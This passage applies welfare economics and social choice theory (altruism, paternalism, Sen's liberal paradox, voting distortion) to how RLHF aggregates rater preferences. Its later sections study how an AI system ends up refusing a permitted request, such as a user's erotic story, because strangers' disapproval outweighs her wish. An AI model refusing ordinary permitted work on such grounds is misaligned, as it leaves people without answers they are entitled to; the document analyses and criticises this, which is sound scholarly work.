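The economist Hanemann disputed Milgrom's conclusion, arguing that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. His argument is close to Hart's complaint about undercounting, but it doesn't answer the example of the flat, because the couple's affection was legitimate and they still made a mistake about the costs.

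A better objection to excluding altruism is that those someone cares about may be missing from the sum. Bergstrom discusses surveys that ask what households would pay for a 10 per cent increase in the number of whooping cranes, which people may value even if they never expect to see one. Cranes can't answer surveys, so if the analyst drops the respondents' concern for them, any interest the birds have in surviving isn't counted. Ruth's patients would also be left out if a system collected data only from its own users, and her wish might be the only sign in the data that they matter. A designer who excludes other-regarding preferences therefore has to find out from another source how the decision affects everyone.

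### Preferences about how things are shared

Some preferences about other people don't repeat anyone's interests. For example, someone may want opportunities to be equal without caring about any particular person who would gain. Manski (2025) argues in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists should include such preferences when they evaluate policies, instead of assuming that everyone is self-centred.

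Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who defends the usual assumption on the grounds that resources should not depend on "the contingent distribution of benevolent and malevolent feelings". Fleurbaey wants to avoid advantages like the one Dana has over Eli. Manski replies that the concept of utility does not restrict what people may care about. If a measure of social welfare is supposed to express a population's values, it should start from the values people have, and experiments show that many people care about how others fare. Manski accepts that this could mean counting the preferences of people who want more inequality or who favour discrimination.

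One of Manski's models shows how much such preferences can matter. A planner can offer a new option to a fraction φ of the population, up to a limit set by supply. Suppose the option is a treatment, and having access to it is worth *v* units on average. People also dislike unequal access, with an average strength of β. If we leave out a separate term for people who simply want access to be wider, average welfare changes by

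$$v\varphi - \beta\varphi(1-\varphi)$$

The dislike of inequality is zero when nobody or everybody has access, and greatest when half the population does. Let *v* be 2 and β be 5. If there is enough for 40 per cent of people, offering it to that 40 per cent adds 0.8 and subtracts 1.2, so the best policy is to offer it to nobody. If there is enough for 80 per cent, offering it to that 80 per cent adds 1.6 and subtracts 0.8, so the best policy is to use the whole supply.

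Withholding the treatment from the 40 per cent is troubling because patients lose something they need on account of other people's strong feelings about unequal access. Double counting can't explain the problem, since the wish for equal access doesn't duplicate any patient's interest. A planner who thinks equality matters could build that into the social formula directly, for example by giving extra weight to the worst off, and defend it as a moral judgement. Access to the treatment would then no longer depend on how intensely people dislike inequality in access. Manski's approach has the advantage that planners can't impose their own view of equality on a population that doesn't share it.

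Ordinary choices may also contain very little evidence about such preferences. In a large population, one person's choice has almost no effect on the overall distribution. Manski proves that if it has no effect at all, and people always want more for themselves when the distribution stays the same, even committed egalitarians will choose whatever is best for themselves. The same people might give up some of their own prosperity for equality if they were setting the policy. Manski notes that small donations to large charities don't fit this prediction. Where the prediction does hold, a system could study millions of purchases and learn nothing about what the buyers think is fair. Manski recommends surveys that pose hypothetical choices instead.

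### Wanting for others what they would not choose

The calculation in which equal concern cancels out assumed that people value each other's gains in proportion to what those gains are worth to the recipients. Paternalistic altruists don't do this, because their concern doesn't follow the other person's wishes. Real paternalistic policies are poor evidence of how common such altruism is. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) point out in *What Motivates Paternalism* that these policies usually affect third parties as well, and that people disagree about whether they work. An experiment can remove these complications.

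In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (2007), Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist let people donate either money or nicotine patches to a smoker with diabetes. The smoker was willing to pay for patches, but less than the market price, and so would have preferred the money. Average donations were 40 per cent larger when people could give patches than when they could give money. When people could give both, more than 90 per cent of the donations were patches. The results held in three further experiments, which varied the framing or used food stamps or exercise.

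The donors may have thought they understood the smoker's interests better than the smoker did, and they may have been right. Either way, many of them wanted the smoker to have something the smoker wouldn't have bought with the money. Mori also cites research showing that in many health settings people take fewer risks when choosing for others than for themselves.

Suppose Dana smokes, and a clinic can give her nicotine patches, which she values at 3, or cash, which she values at 4. Her two friends each value her having the patches at 2 and the cash at 1. The totals are 7 for the patches and 6 for the cash, so the clinic gives her the patches, even though the decision affects only her own life and she would rather have the cash. This problem would remain even if everyone cared equally about everyone else, because the friends aren't trying to give Dana more of what she wants.

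Paternalistic concern can also change the right answer in a cost-benefit study. Bergstrom reports a result by the economist Michael Jones-Lee that when people's concern for others is limited to their safety, the appropriate measure of a safety project's benefit lies between the sum of private values and the larger sum that includes altruism.

### Deferring to people about their own outcomes

Mori proposes an axiom, *individual sovereignty*, that would prevent the clinic from giving Dana the patches. If two gambles differ only in what might happen to one person, the axiom requires society to rank them as that person does. Mori assumes that each person's utility splits cleanly into self-regarding and other-regarding parts, and that society, like each individual, ranks gambles by their average utility.

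Under these assumptions, the social ranking satisfies sovereignty exactly when social utility has the form

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x_i)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s own outcome, *u*ᵢ is *i*'s self-regarding utility, and each weight *w*ᵢ is positive. The proof begins with the gambles in Fishburn's condition, which differ only in how they pair Dana's outcomes with other people's. Dana is indifferent between them, so sovereignty requires society to be indifferent too. Social utility therefore also splits into one part that depends on Dana's outcome and another that depends on everyone else's. The same reasoning applies to each person.

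We can move from one social outcome to another by changing one person's outcome at a time. Each step changes social utility by an amount that depends only on the person whose outcome changes, so social utility must be a sum of separate terms, one for each person.

To find the form of Dana's term, we can hold everyone else's outcome fixed and consider gambles over hers. Under Sovereignty, society ranks these gambles exactly as Dana does. Two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero point and scale, so Dana's term must be her self-regarding utility multiplied by a positive number, which is her weight.

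The friends' preference for patches can affect this formula only through the size of the weights, if at all. The axiom also rules out some familiar laws. A government violates sovereignty if it requires a car passenger to wear a seat belt because it is more cautious than the passenger, even if both agree that serious injury is bad.

Sovereignty doesn't prevent double counting, however. In the medicine example, the friends value Dana's recovery in proportion to what it is worth to her, so the full total equals twice her self-regarding utility plus Eli's. This sum has positive weights and satisfies the axiom. Mori's theorem excludes paternalism, and the dispute about Dana's friends becomes one about how much weight she should have.

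The theorem also depends on being able to change one person's outcome without changing anyone else's. Mori gives the example of assigning three houses to three people. Nobody can move without someone else moving too, so sovereignty never applies, and the social ranking can be anything. With a spare house, people can move one at a time, and the theorem holds. Similarly, if the clinic must give its dose to Dana or Eli, sovereignty doesn't restrict the choice. If it may also leave the dose unused, giving it to Dana instead of wasting it changes only her outcome, and the weighted sum follows.

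### Setting the weights

Giving everyone a weight of 1 means little until their utilities are on a common scale. People's choices don't show whether one unit of utility for Dana is as much as one unit for Eli. Mori suggests taking this comparison from people's concern for one another. Someone who gives to one charity when they could have given to another has already judged whose gain matters more.

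For this purpose, Mori assumes that everyone's full utility is a weighted sum of everyone's self-regarding utilities. Let α with the subscripts *i* and *j* be the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. All these weights must be positive, so nobody is hostile or completely indifferent to anyone else, and nobody is paternalistic. Mori acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. The social weight of person *j* is then the geometric mean of the weights that everybody, including *j*, gives to *j*:

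$$w_j = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\Big)^{1/n}$$

Suppose Dana gives herself a weight of 1 and Eli a weight of 1/4, while Eli gives each of them a weight of 1. Dana's social weight is √(1 × 1) = 1, and Eli's is √(1/4 × 1) = 1/2. The dose would add 4 to social utility if Dana got it and 2.5 if Eli did, so it goes to Dana.

Eli loses because he is generous. If he cared as little about Dana as she does about him, both would have a social weight of 1/2 and he would get the dose. The rule therefore rewards people for caring less about others, or for pretending to, so a system that used it would need protection against false reports.

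The formula does solve the problem of scale. Suppose the designer measures Dana's utility in units a tenth as large, so that her weights become 10 and 2.5. Adding the two people's utilities would then raise Dana's total weight from 1.6 times Eli's to more than three times his. The geometric mean instead multiplies both social weights by √10, so Dana's remains twice Eli's.

For three or more people, Mori proves that this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms:

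- *Unanimity*: if everyone has the same preferences, society has them too.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which preferences, so concern for Dana counts the same whether it comes from her or from someone else.
- *Independence of outside concerns*: when a decision affects only some people, the social ranking depends only on preferences about those people.

The last axiom means, for example, that if a student changes her mind about which school she wants for herself, this shouldn't affect how society compares school places for two other students.

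The geometric mean follows from how exchange rates between people combine. If one unit for Dana is worth two for Eli, and one unit for Eli is worth three for a third person, Faye, then one unit for Dana must be worth six for Faye. Each individual's rates must multiply in this way, and so must society's. Ordinary averages of individual rates usually break this pattern, and given unanimity and anonymity, only the geometric mean always preserves it. With just Dana and Eli there is no such chain, so the axioms allow other rules. Dana values a unit for herself at four for Eli, and Eli values a unit for either of them equally, so society could also use the ordinary average of their rates and treat a unit for Dana as worth 2.5 for Eli.

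Mori accepts that taking weights from people's concern for each other raises a serious problem, because their prejudices carry over into the social weights. People may give less weight to others because of race, gender or class, and someone with many friends may count for more than someone with none. Under this rule, if 100 people in a population of 1,000 cut the weight they give Eli to a millionth of what it was, his social weight falls by about 75 per cent, even if none of them wishes him harm.

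Mori suggests treating the formula as a description of how political systems weigh people. On that reading, the danger of prejudice is a reason to have courts and constitutions that are less responsive to public feeling. A designer who wants a rule to follow would probably do better to choose a common scale openly and give everyone equal weight on it. Any scale involves a moral judgement, but people can see this one and challenge it, and it doesn't depend on how popular anyone is.

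### When everyone agrees

Mori's geometric rule can also reject a proposal that everybody wants. Suppose Dana gives a weight of 1 to herself, Eli and Faye. Eli and Faye each give a weight of 1 to themselves and to Dana, but only 1/8 to each other. Under the proposal, Dana would lose 11 units, and Eli and Faye would each gain 10.

| | Weights on Dana, Eli and Faye | Value of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
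| Dana | 1, 1, 1 | −11 + 10 + 10 = 9 |
| Eli | 1, 1, 1/8 | −11 + 10 + 1.25 = 0.25 |
| Faye | 1, 1/8, 1 | −11 + 1.25 + 10 = 0.25 |
| Society, geometric mean | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | −11 + 5 + 5 = −1 |

All three people favour the proposal, including Dana, who would bear the whole cost, but the social ranking places it below the alternative. The rule therefore violates the *Pareto principle*, which holds that society should prefer one option to another whenever everyone does.

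When people are paternalistic, sovereignty can conflict with the Pareto principle, whatever the weights. Suppose Eli smokes too. He and Dana each prefer cash to patches for themselves by 1 unit, but prefer patches to cash for each other by 2 units. Each is therefore better off by 1 unit with patches for both than with cash for both, so both support a policy of patches. But sovereignty requires cash for both, because each prefers cash for themselves. This conflict is closely related to Sen's liberal paradox.

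Mori keeps sovereignty and gives up the Pareto principle, whereas Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The ethical mirror*, keep the Pareto principle and therefore have to give up sovereignty. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on their own consumption, and a paternalistic part, which depends on everyone's consumption. The paternalistic parts then almost entirely determine any measure of social welfare that rises with each person's utility.

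Social welfare must therefore closely follow people's ethical views. Eden and Piacquadio find, for instance, that people's dislike of income inequality among strangers tightly limits how much inequality the social ranking can tolerate or reject. If people are paternalistic about other people's choices, the social ranking must be too.

A larger version of the patches example shows how self-regarding preferences can lose nearly all their influence. Imagine a town of 10,000 smokers. Each values cash for themselves 1 unit more than patches, but also values each other smoker having patches at 0.01 units. If the whole town gets patches, each person loses 1 unit from their own patches and gains almost 100 from everyone else's. All 10,000 people favour the policy, so anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must favour it too, without adding or comparing utilities across people.

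The Pareto principle is hard to reject when people want things for themselves, since going against a unanimous wish would benefit nobody. It is less persuasive in the town, where everyone gets something they would refuse if the choice were about them alone. Its force there depends on whether people's wishes about each other are pertinent. If having one's neighbours use patches really makes one's own life go better, everyone in the town is better off by nearly 99 units, and insisting on sovereignty would deprive them of this large gain. If it doesn't, everyone is worse off by 1. The Pareto principle applies equally in both cases because it depends only on what people prefer, whatever their reasons.

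So a designer who wants to measure benefit can't rely on unanimity until someone has settled which preferences are pertinent. A designer who wants to carry out a group's shared aims has a better reason to rely on it, since the smokers do want the policy. Sovereignty rests on a different idea, that people should have authority over what affects only them. Someone can believe that even if the smokers would gain from the policy.

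### Votes by people who consider others

Adding up utilities requires knowing how strongly people feel. Ballots and single comparisons of two AI answers record only which options people prefer. When the data are this limited, people's concern for others can improve the result.

In *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) describe 100 voters split evenly between options A and B. Each supporter of A gets 1 unit of welfare from A and nothing from B. Each supporter of B gets 100 units from B and nothing from A. Total welfare is 50 under A and 5,000 under B, but the vote is tied, so a tie-break may choose A. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the worst possible ratio between the total welfare of the best option and that of the winner. The ratio is 100 in this example and can be arbitrarily large in others. Without further assumptions, no rule that picks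 a winner from rankings without using chance can limit this ratio.

Suppose instead that voters are *public-spirited*, meaning that they give some weight γ to the average utility of everyone, including themselves. Voter *i* then ranks each option *x* by

$$v_i(x) = (1-\gamma)\,u_i(x) + \gamma\,\bar{u}(x)$$

where *ū*(*x*) is the average. In the example, the average is 0.5 for A and 50 for B. A supporter of A therefore values A at 1 − 0.5γ and B at 50γ, and switches to B once γ is above about 0.02. Giving the public good a weight of just 2 per cent would be enough to make the vote unanimous.

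Public spirit limits how bad the winner can be, though it doesn't always produce the best outcome. If B has a much higher total than A, a public-spirited voter will put A first only if A benefits that voter a lot personally. When many voters put A first, those benefits add up, so A's total can't be very small. Flanigan and colleagues use this to derive exact limits for several voting rules. The table shows the limits when every voter has a γ of 0.5.

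| Rule | How an option wins | Worst ratio, 10 options | Worst ratio, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 11 | 101 |
| Copeland | Beats the most other options head to head | 9 | 9 |
| Veto | Fewest last places | No limit | No limit |

Copeland's limit doesn't depend on the number of options, but it is weak when public spirit is low, rising to 361 at a γ of 0.1. These limits describe worst cases. Flanigan and colleagues prove that no reasonable voting rule can guarantee that more public spirit will improve every election.

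*The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to votes on which public projects to fund within a budget. The guaranteed limit on distortion tightens as the ballots cover more bundles of projects, until it no longer grows with the size of the problem.

These results are consistent with Milgrom's argument. When everyone has the same γ, each voter gives equal weight to all the others, so the extra concern cancels out when we add up the *v*ᵢ, and the total equals the selfish total. But in a vote, this concern adds information about how much other people stand to gain, which selfish rankings leave out. Dana's friends would not improve a vote in the same way, because they care about her and not about Eli. Flanigan and colleagues distinguish public spirit from altruism towards particular people for a similar reason.

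A developer who has only comparisons might therefore do well to ask raters which answer would be best for everyone. The limits don't apply directly to ordinary RLHF, because Flanigan and colleagues study rules that don't use chance, while Wojtowicz and colleagues found that RLHF can have the same effect as letting a randomly drawn rater decide. But public spirit seems likely to help RLHF for the same reason. If all raters judge an answer partly by what it does for everyone, a randomly drawn rater is more likely to choose one that serves people well.

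Raters would also need some idea of how other people would benefit. Flanigan and colleagues show that their limits weaken gradually as voters' estimates of these benefits get worse, and that Copeland's limit gets worse by only a constant factor if up to half the voters have no public spirit. They suggest that discussion before a vote could help, citing evidence that it can make people more public-spirited and more sympathetic to members of other groups. A rater who sees two lines from a stranger about a seven-day fast knows very little about what other users need. A developer who asks raters to judge on everyone's behalf should therefore first tell them who those users are and what has happened to people who received each kind of answer.

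## Preferences about what an AI system may give to other people

Raters who judge an AI system's answers on everyone's behalf will sometimes want to withhold an answer that someone else would be glad to have. Suppose Marta asks for an erotic short story to read at home, which is worth 3 units to her. Two raters who will never meet her each assign a value of −2 to her having it. If the developer adds up the scores, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the system refuses. It also refuses if the developer goes by majority vote, because two of the three labels are against giving her the story.

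An ordinary reward model would also score refusal above the story. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with refusal set at 0, Marta would choose the story 95 per cent of the time and each rater would choose it 12 per cent of the time. In a large dataset from people like these three, about 40 per cent of the labels would favour the story, and the reward model would give it a score of about −0.42. Marta probably isn't in the dataset, and without her the score would fall to −2.

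Hiring a more representative mix of raters may not help a user who wants something most people disapprove of. If one person in twenty wants erotic stories and the other nineteen disapprove, a perfectly representative panel will still lead the AI system to refuse them to everybody.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to do as well as possible for the group the system serves worst. In Marta's case, its result depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point, because comparisons determine only the gaps between utilities. If refusal counts as 0 for everyone, the lowest score is −2 with the story and 0 without it, so the system refuses. If the story counts as 0 for everyone, the lowest score is 0 with the story and −3 without it, so the system writes it.

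### Fear of harm and disapproval

The two raters have what Stanford's textbook chapter calls nosy preferences, but so does someone who doesn't want strangers to get bomb-making instructions. A developer who treats these preferences alike will get one case or the other wrong.

A bomb can kill people, and their own survival plainly concerns them. Suppose the instructions are worth 3 units to the person who asks, and they raise the chance of death for each of 10,000 neighbours by one in a million. If a death counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 10 units, so the answer does more harm than good. This calculation doesn't include anybody's opinion about bombs. The neighbours' risk counts even if they never hear of the request, and it would count just as much if every rater approved of the answer. If the instructions added nothing to a school chemistry book, the objection would be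 much weaker. The developer needs a good estimate of the danger, and polling raters is a poor way to get one.

Marta's story affects the two raters only through what they think of it. Under the own-sake test, their disapproval usually has no bearing on their welfare, but a theory that counts every desire would count it in full. Some raters may also be distressed by the thought of what strangers read, which raises the same difficulty as painful envy.

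Chang argues that people's wish not to come across pornography is a legitimate reason to restrict public displays of it, provided that the wish concerns the sexual experience they want for themselves and not how others should live. This wish is easier to respect in a private chat than on a street, where everybody walks past the same poster. A rater who dislikes erotica can keep it out of his own chats without stopping Marta from getting it in hers. He would have to read erotic stories to rate them, but the developer can let him skip those.

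The request for a seven-day fasting schedule is harder to classify because the danger is mainly to the user who asks for it. Chang quotes John Stuart Mill's view that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to override their choice, and contrasts it with Harsanyi's, which allows interference if it is judged by the person's own informed preferences. On Harsanyi's view, whether the user would still want the schedule after learning the risks matters far more than whether the rater likes the idea.

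### The prude, the lewd and the book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with the complaint that majority decisions can be illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would like them white. It should also let you sleep on your belly, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to insist that you sleep on your back. Letting Marta have the story likewise goes against the wishes of a majority but not against a unanimous wish, since she wants it herself.

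Sen then shows that personal freedom can conflict even with a preference everyone shares. His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather suffer through it than think of Lewd enjoying it.

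| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd's ranking | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |
| Prude's ranking | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Sen asks for a social ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle and what he calls *minimal liberalism*. The second condition gives at least two people a private sphere, meaning at least one pair of outcomes that society must rank as that person does. Here each person decides whether to read the book. The ranking then goes wrong in three steps:

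1. "Lewd reads" and "No one reads" differ only in what Lewd does. Lewd prefers to read, so society must rank "Lewd reads" above "No one reads".
2. "No one reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does. Prude prefers not to, so society must rank "No one reads" above "Prude reads".
3. Both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society must rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

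The ranking is now a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, it must rank another one higher. A rule that has to work for every possible set of preferences must work for these, so no such rule can meet both conditions without a cycle.

The book covers the case in which the two protected pairs share one outcome. If two people have the same protected pair, their rights conflict when they disagree about it. If the pairs share no outcome, let the first person decide between *a* and *b*, and the second between *c* and *d*. Suppose the first ranks the outcomes *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst, the second ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and everyone else also prefers *d* to *a* and *b* to *c*. Then *a* beats *b* by the first person's right, *b* beats *c* unanimously, *c* beats *d* by the second person's right, and *d* beats *a* unanimously. Every outcome is beaten by another, which completes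 the proof. Mori's sovereignty axiom is stronger than minimal liberalism because it protects everyone and also covers gambles.

Sen concluded that society should sometimes set the Pareto principle aside. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes another response, which requires the principle and the rights to be compatible only when people's preferences are tolerant. Lewd's and Prude's preferences are not tolerant, because each meddles in the other's reading. Some critics also object that Sen's condition misdescribes rights. One might say, for instance, that Lewd's right lets him pick up the book or leave it, but gives him no power over a social ranking. This removes the contradiction, but if both people use their rights, Lewd reads the book, and both would have preferred Prude to read it.

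Chang thinks liberals can keep both principles if people may give up their rights. Prude could agree to read the book on condition that Lewd doesn't. Nobody forces either of them, and both get an outcome they prefer. Whether this makes them better off depends on whether their wishes about each other are pertinent, as with the smokers who all wanted patches for one another.

### From voters to raters

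*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem and an older theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. Mishra assumes that the raters represent the users, that each rater can rank a model's outputs consistently, and that a voting rule must combine their rankings whatever those rankings are. Arrow proved that if such a rule produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's views on those two, then one person dictates the result.

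Mishra infers that there is no single correct voting rule for RLHF, and recommends that developers disclose the one they use. The choice of rule can change which option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each put a different option first.

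Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that no democratic process can produce one model that respects every user's private preferences. For example, a student might want a classroom assistant to avoid language she considers racist, and other users should have no say in that. Mishra also claims that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way, and recommends building families of models for particular groups or tasks.

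Sen's theorem shows that rights and unanimity conflict for *some* sets of preferences, not that every user of every system loses something. A developer who gives up the Pareto principle in private matters can respect many people's choices at once, as long as the rights don't conflict with each other. A single model can also give different users different answers. It can write Marta's story and keep such stories out of another user's chats.

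Mishra's example doesn't produce a cycle either. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: (1) that it is fascist, (2) that it isn't, and (3) that the matter is complicated. Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra's liberal, respecting the raters' rights, puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. Both raters also put 3 above 1, so unanimity is consistent with those rights, and statement 2 ranks first without contradiction. Treating the choice of statement as a private matter is also odd, since a shared model would make the same statement to everyone who asks.

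Building models for narrower groups may still be a good idea, but the theorem applies even to a group of two, like Lewd and Prude. A smaller group helps if its members have similar tastes or are content to leave each other alone, and neither is guaranteed. A model for a small religious community might serve most members well and still refuse to discuss doubts with a member who has them, because her neighbours supplied the ratings.

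Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, raise a more general doubt about applying voting theorems to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible answers are endless, each rater compares only a few, and the resulting reward function must also score answers nobody has rated. Some standard requirements then have no clear meaning. For instance, a developer can't require that an answer most raters put first should win, because RLHF doesn't pick a single winner.

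Other requirements, such as unanimity, need rewriting. Dai and Fleisig's version applies to people who never rated anything and to answers that nobody has seen. If everyone in the population would prefer one answer to another by more than some margin, the reward function must score the preferred answer higher by more than that margin. A developer can't check this from the labels alone, because it depends on how well the reward model generalises.

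Some voting theory does carry over under specific conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the best fit to the Bradley–Terry model ranks options in the same order as the *Borda count*, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. It also reports that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if a single rater labels each comparison. The match with Borda requires an unrestricted reward function. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward function that is linear in an answer's features can't reproduce the Borda count, so a developer who uses one can't rely on Borda's guarantees. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when people's utilities are linear in such features, alignment is a case of linear social choice, so theorems proved for that setting apply directly.

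Sen's theorem applies even when the supply of possible answers is endless, because three outcomes are enough to produce the conflict. A reward function gives each outcome a number, so its ranking can't be cyclic, and it must violate either the Pareto principle or somebody's right. Suppose equal numbers of Lewds and Prudes compare all three outcomes equally often. Each pair of one Lewd and one Prude gives "Prude reads" 3 Borda points, "No one reads" 2 and "Lewd reads" 1. The reward model would follow the unanimous preference and override both people's rights.

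Ordinary RLHF collects even less. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so they might compare giving Lewd the book with refusing him, but not giving it to Lewd with giving it to Prude. The data therefore include Prude's vote on Lewd's request but not the unanimous preference that completes Sen's cycle. The majority that objects to pink walls is a more pressing problem for a developer than the paradox.

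### What each remedy does with disapproval

Four remedies could protect Marta, and they differ in what happens to the raters' disapproval.

| Remedy | The raters' disapproval | Marta's story | Bomb instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected choices | Has no effect on protected requests | Allowed if her request is on the list | Refused, if the list covers only requests that endanger nobody else |
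| Personal settings within limits | Governs the raters' own chats | Allowed if the limits permit it | Refused under the limits |
| Rating only by those affected | Drops out, unless disapproving counts as being affected | Allowed | Refused, if the people at risk have a say |
| Agreement across opposed groups | Counts only when opposed groups share it | Depends on who objects | Refused, if both groups see the danger |

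Protected choices follow the philosopher Robert Nozick's answer to Sen. As Chang reports it, people's rights fix some features of the world first, and any social ranking then applies only to the possibilities that are left. A developer could list kinds of request that affect only the person who makes them, and prevent ratings from making the system refuse them. Raters could still say which of two erotic stories is better written. As with Dworkin's rights, nobody would need to know why the raters objected.

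But rigid rights can block agreements that everybody wants. Suppose one of two friends likes betting tips and the other likes diet plans, and each worries about the other's habit more than they value their own. Both would accept a deal in which neither gets what they like. On Chang's view of rights, an assistant should let the friends make that deal, perhaps with a setting that both have to switch on. The raters can't make such a deal on Marta's behalf, because she hasn't agreed to give anything up.

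Dai and Fleisig separate preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must affect all users, which suggests a basis for the second remedy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes personalisation that respects "legitimate individual variation" within universal safety constraints. A rater's dislike of erotica would then shape only his own assistant. But if raters help to decide which variation is legitimate, the two who objected to Marta's story can object again at that stage. To protect her, the safety constraints would need to be based on evidence of harm.

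Recent experiments suggest that personal settings can adapt a model's output to individual users, though unevenly. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compares seven ways to adjust a model to each user's sensitivity to toxic language without retraining it. Some change the prompt, some steer the model while it writes, and one kind ranks finished answers. Methods that match a user's sensitivity better may produce less fluent text or lose some of the model's knowledge. Good averages can also hide differences between demographic groups. The user profiles are uncertain too, because they may reflect the toxic content people have been exposed to as much as what they can tolerate. Someone who has received years of abuse could end up with a setting meant for people who don't mind it. The study treats such settings as a limited layer, open to inspection, inside broader safety rules.

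*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) finds that models follow socially approved values, such as concern for others, more readily than values to do with a person's own success or status. Personalisation improved the match for both, but some value priorities remained less well served. If pooled ratings are part of the cause, other people's approval still affects the answers a user gets after choosing their own settings. The paper warns that a method for fitting answers to someone's values could also be used to persuade them, and it treats informed consent that users can withdraw as a precondition for using it.

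As a third remedy, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters by starting from the *stakeholders*, the people a system will affect. If there are too many to ask, a developer could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect or appoint others to rate for them. Dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. Marta is the only obvious stakeholder in her story, so the answer is yes. The 10,000 neighbours have a far larger stake in the bomb instructions than the person who asks for them.

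So the group of stakeholders has to change with the request. If a single panel represented all of the system's users, the people who disapprove of Marta's reading would outnumber those who share her taste, just as before. The remedy also fails if disapproval, like Colin's distaste for Ruth's gift, counts as being affected.

The fourth remedy looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Stanford's chapter describes Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to posts. It models the rating that user *i* gives to note *j* as

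$$u_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + p_i q_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α is how generous the rater is, and ε is noise. The product of the rater's political position *p* and the note's slant *q* captures how much the rater likes the note because it suits their side. The remaining term, β, is the note's quality, and the system shows a note only if β is high enough.

Suppose 80 per cent of raters are on the left, with *p* = 1, and 20 per cent are on the right, with *p* = −1. Left-wing raters give a partisan note 0.9 and right-wing raters give it 0.1, while both groups give a neutral note 0.7. The partisan note has the higher average, at 0.74. If we set μ and α to zero, the model fits the partisan note's ratings with a quality of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4. The neutral note has a quality of 0.7, so it ranks higher.

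A developer could apply the same method to disapproval, but would have to decide whether answers or restrictions need approval from both groups. If answers need it, either group alone can block Marta's story, whereas if restrictions need it, one group's disapproval isn't enough. Under the second rule, a restriction on the bomb instructions could still pass, because people in both groups have reason to fear a bomb.

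The model can still fail Marta, because two groups that agree on little else could both vote to restrict erotica. Religious conservatives might object to it as immoral, and some feminists might object to it as degrading to women. The model would then treat their agreement as a sign that the restriction is good, when it may only show that both groups dislike her taste.
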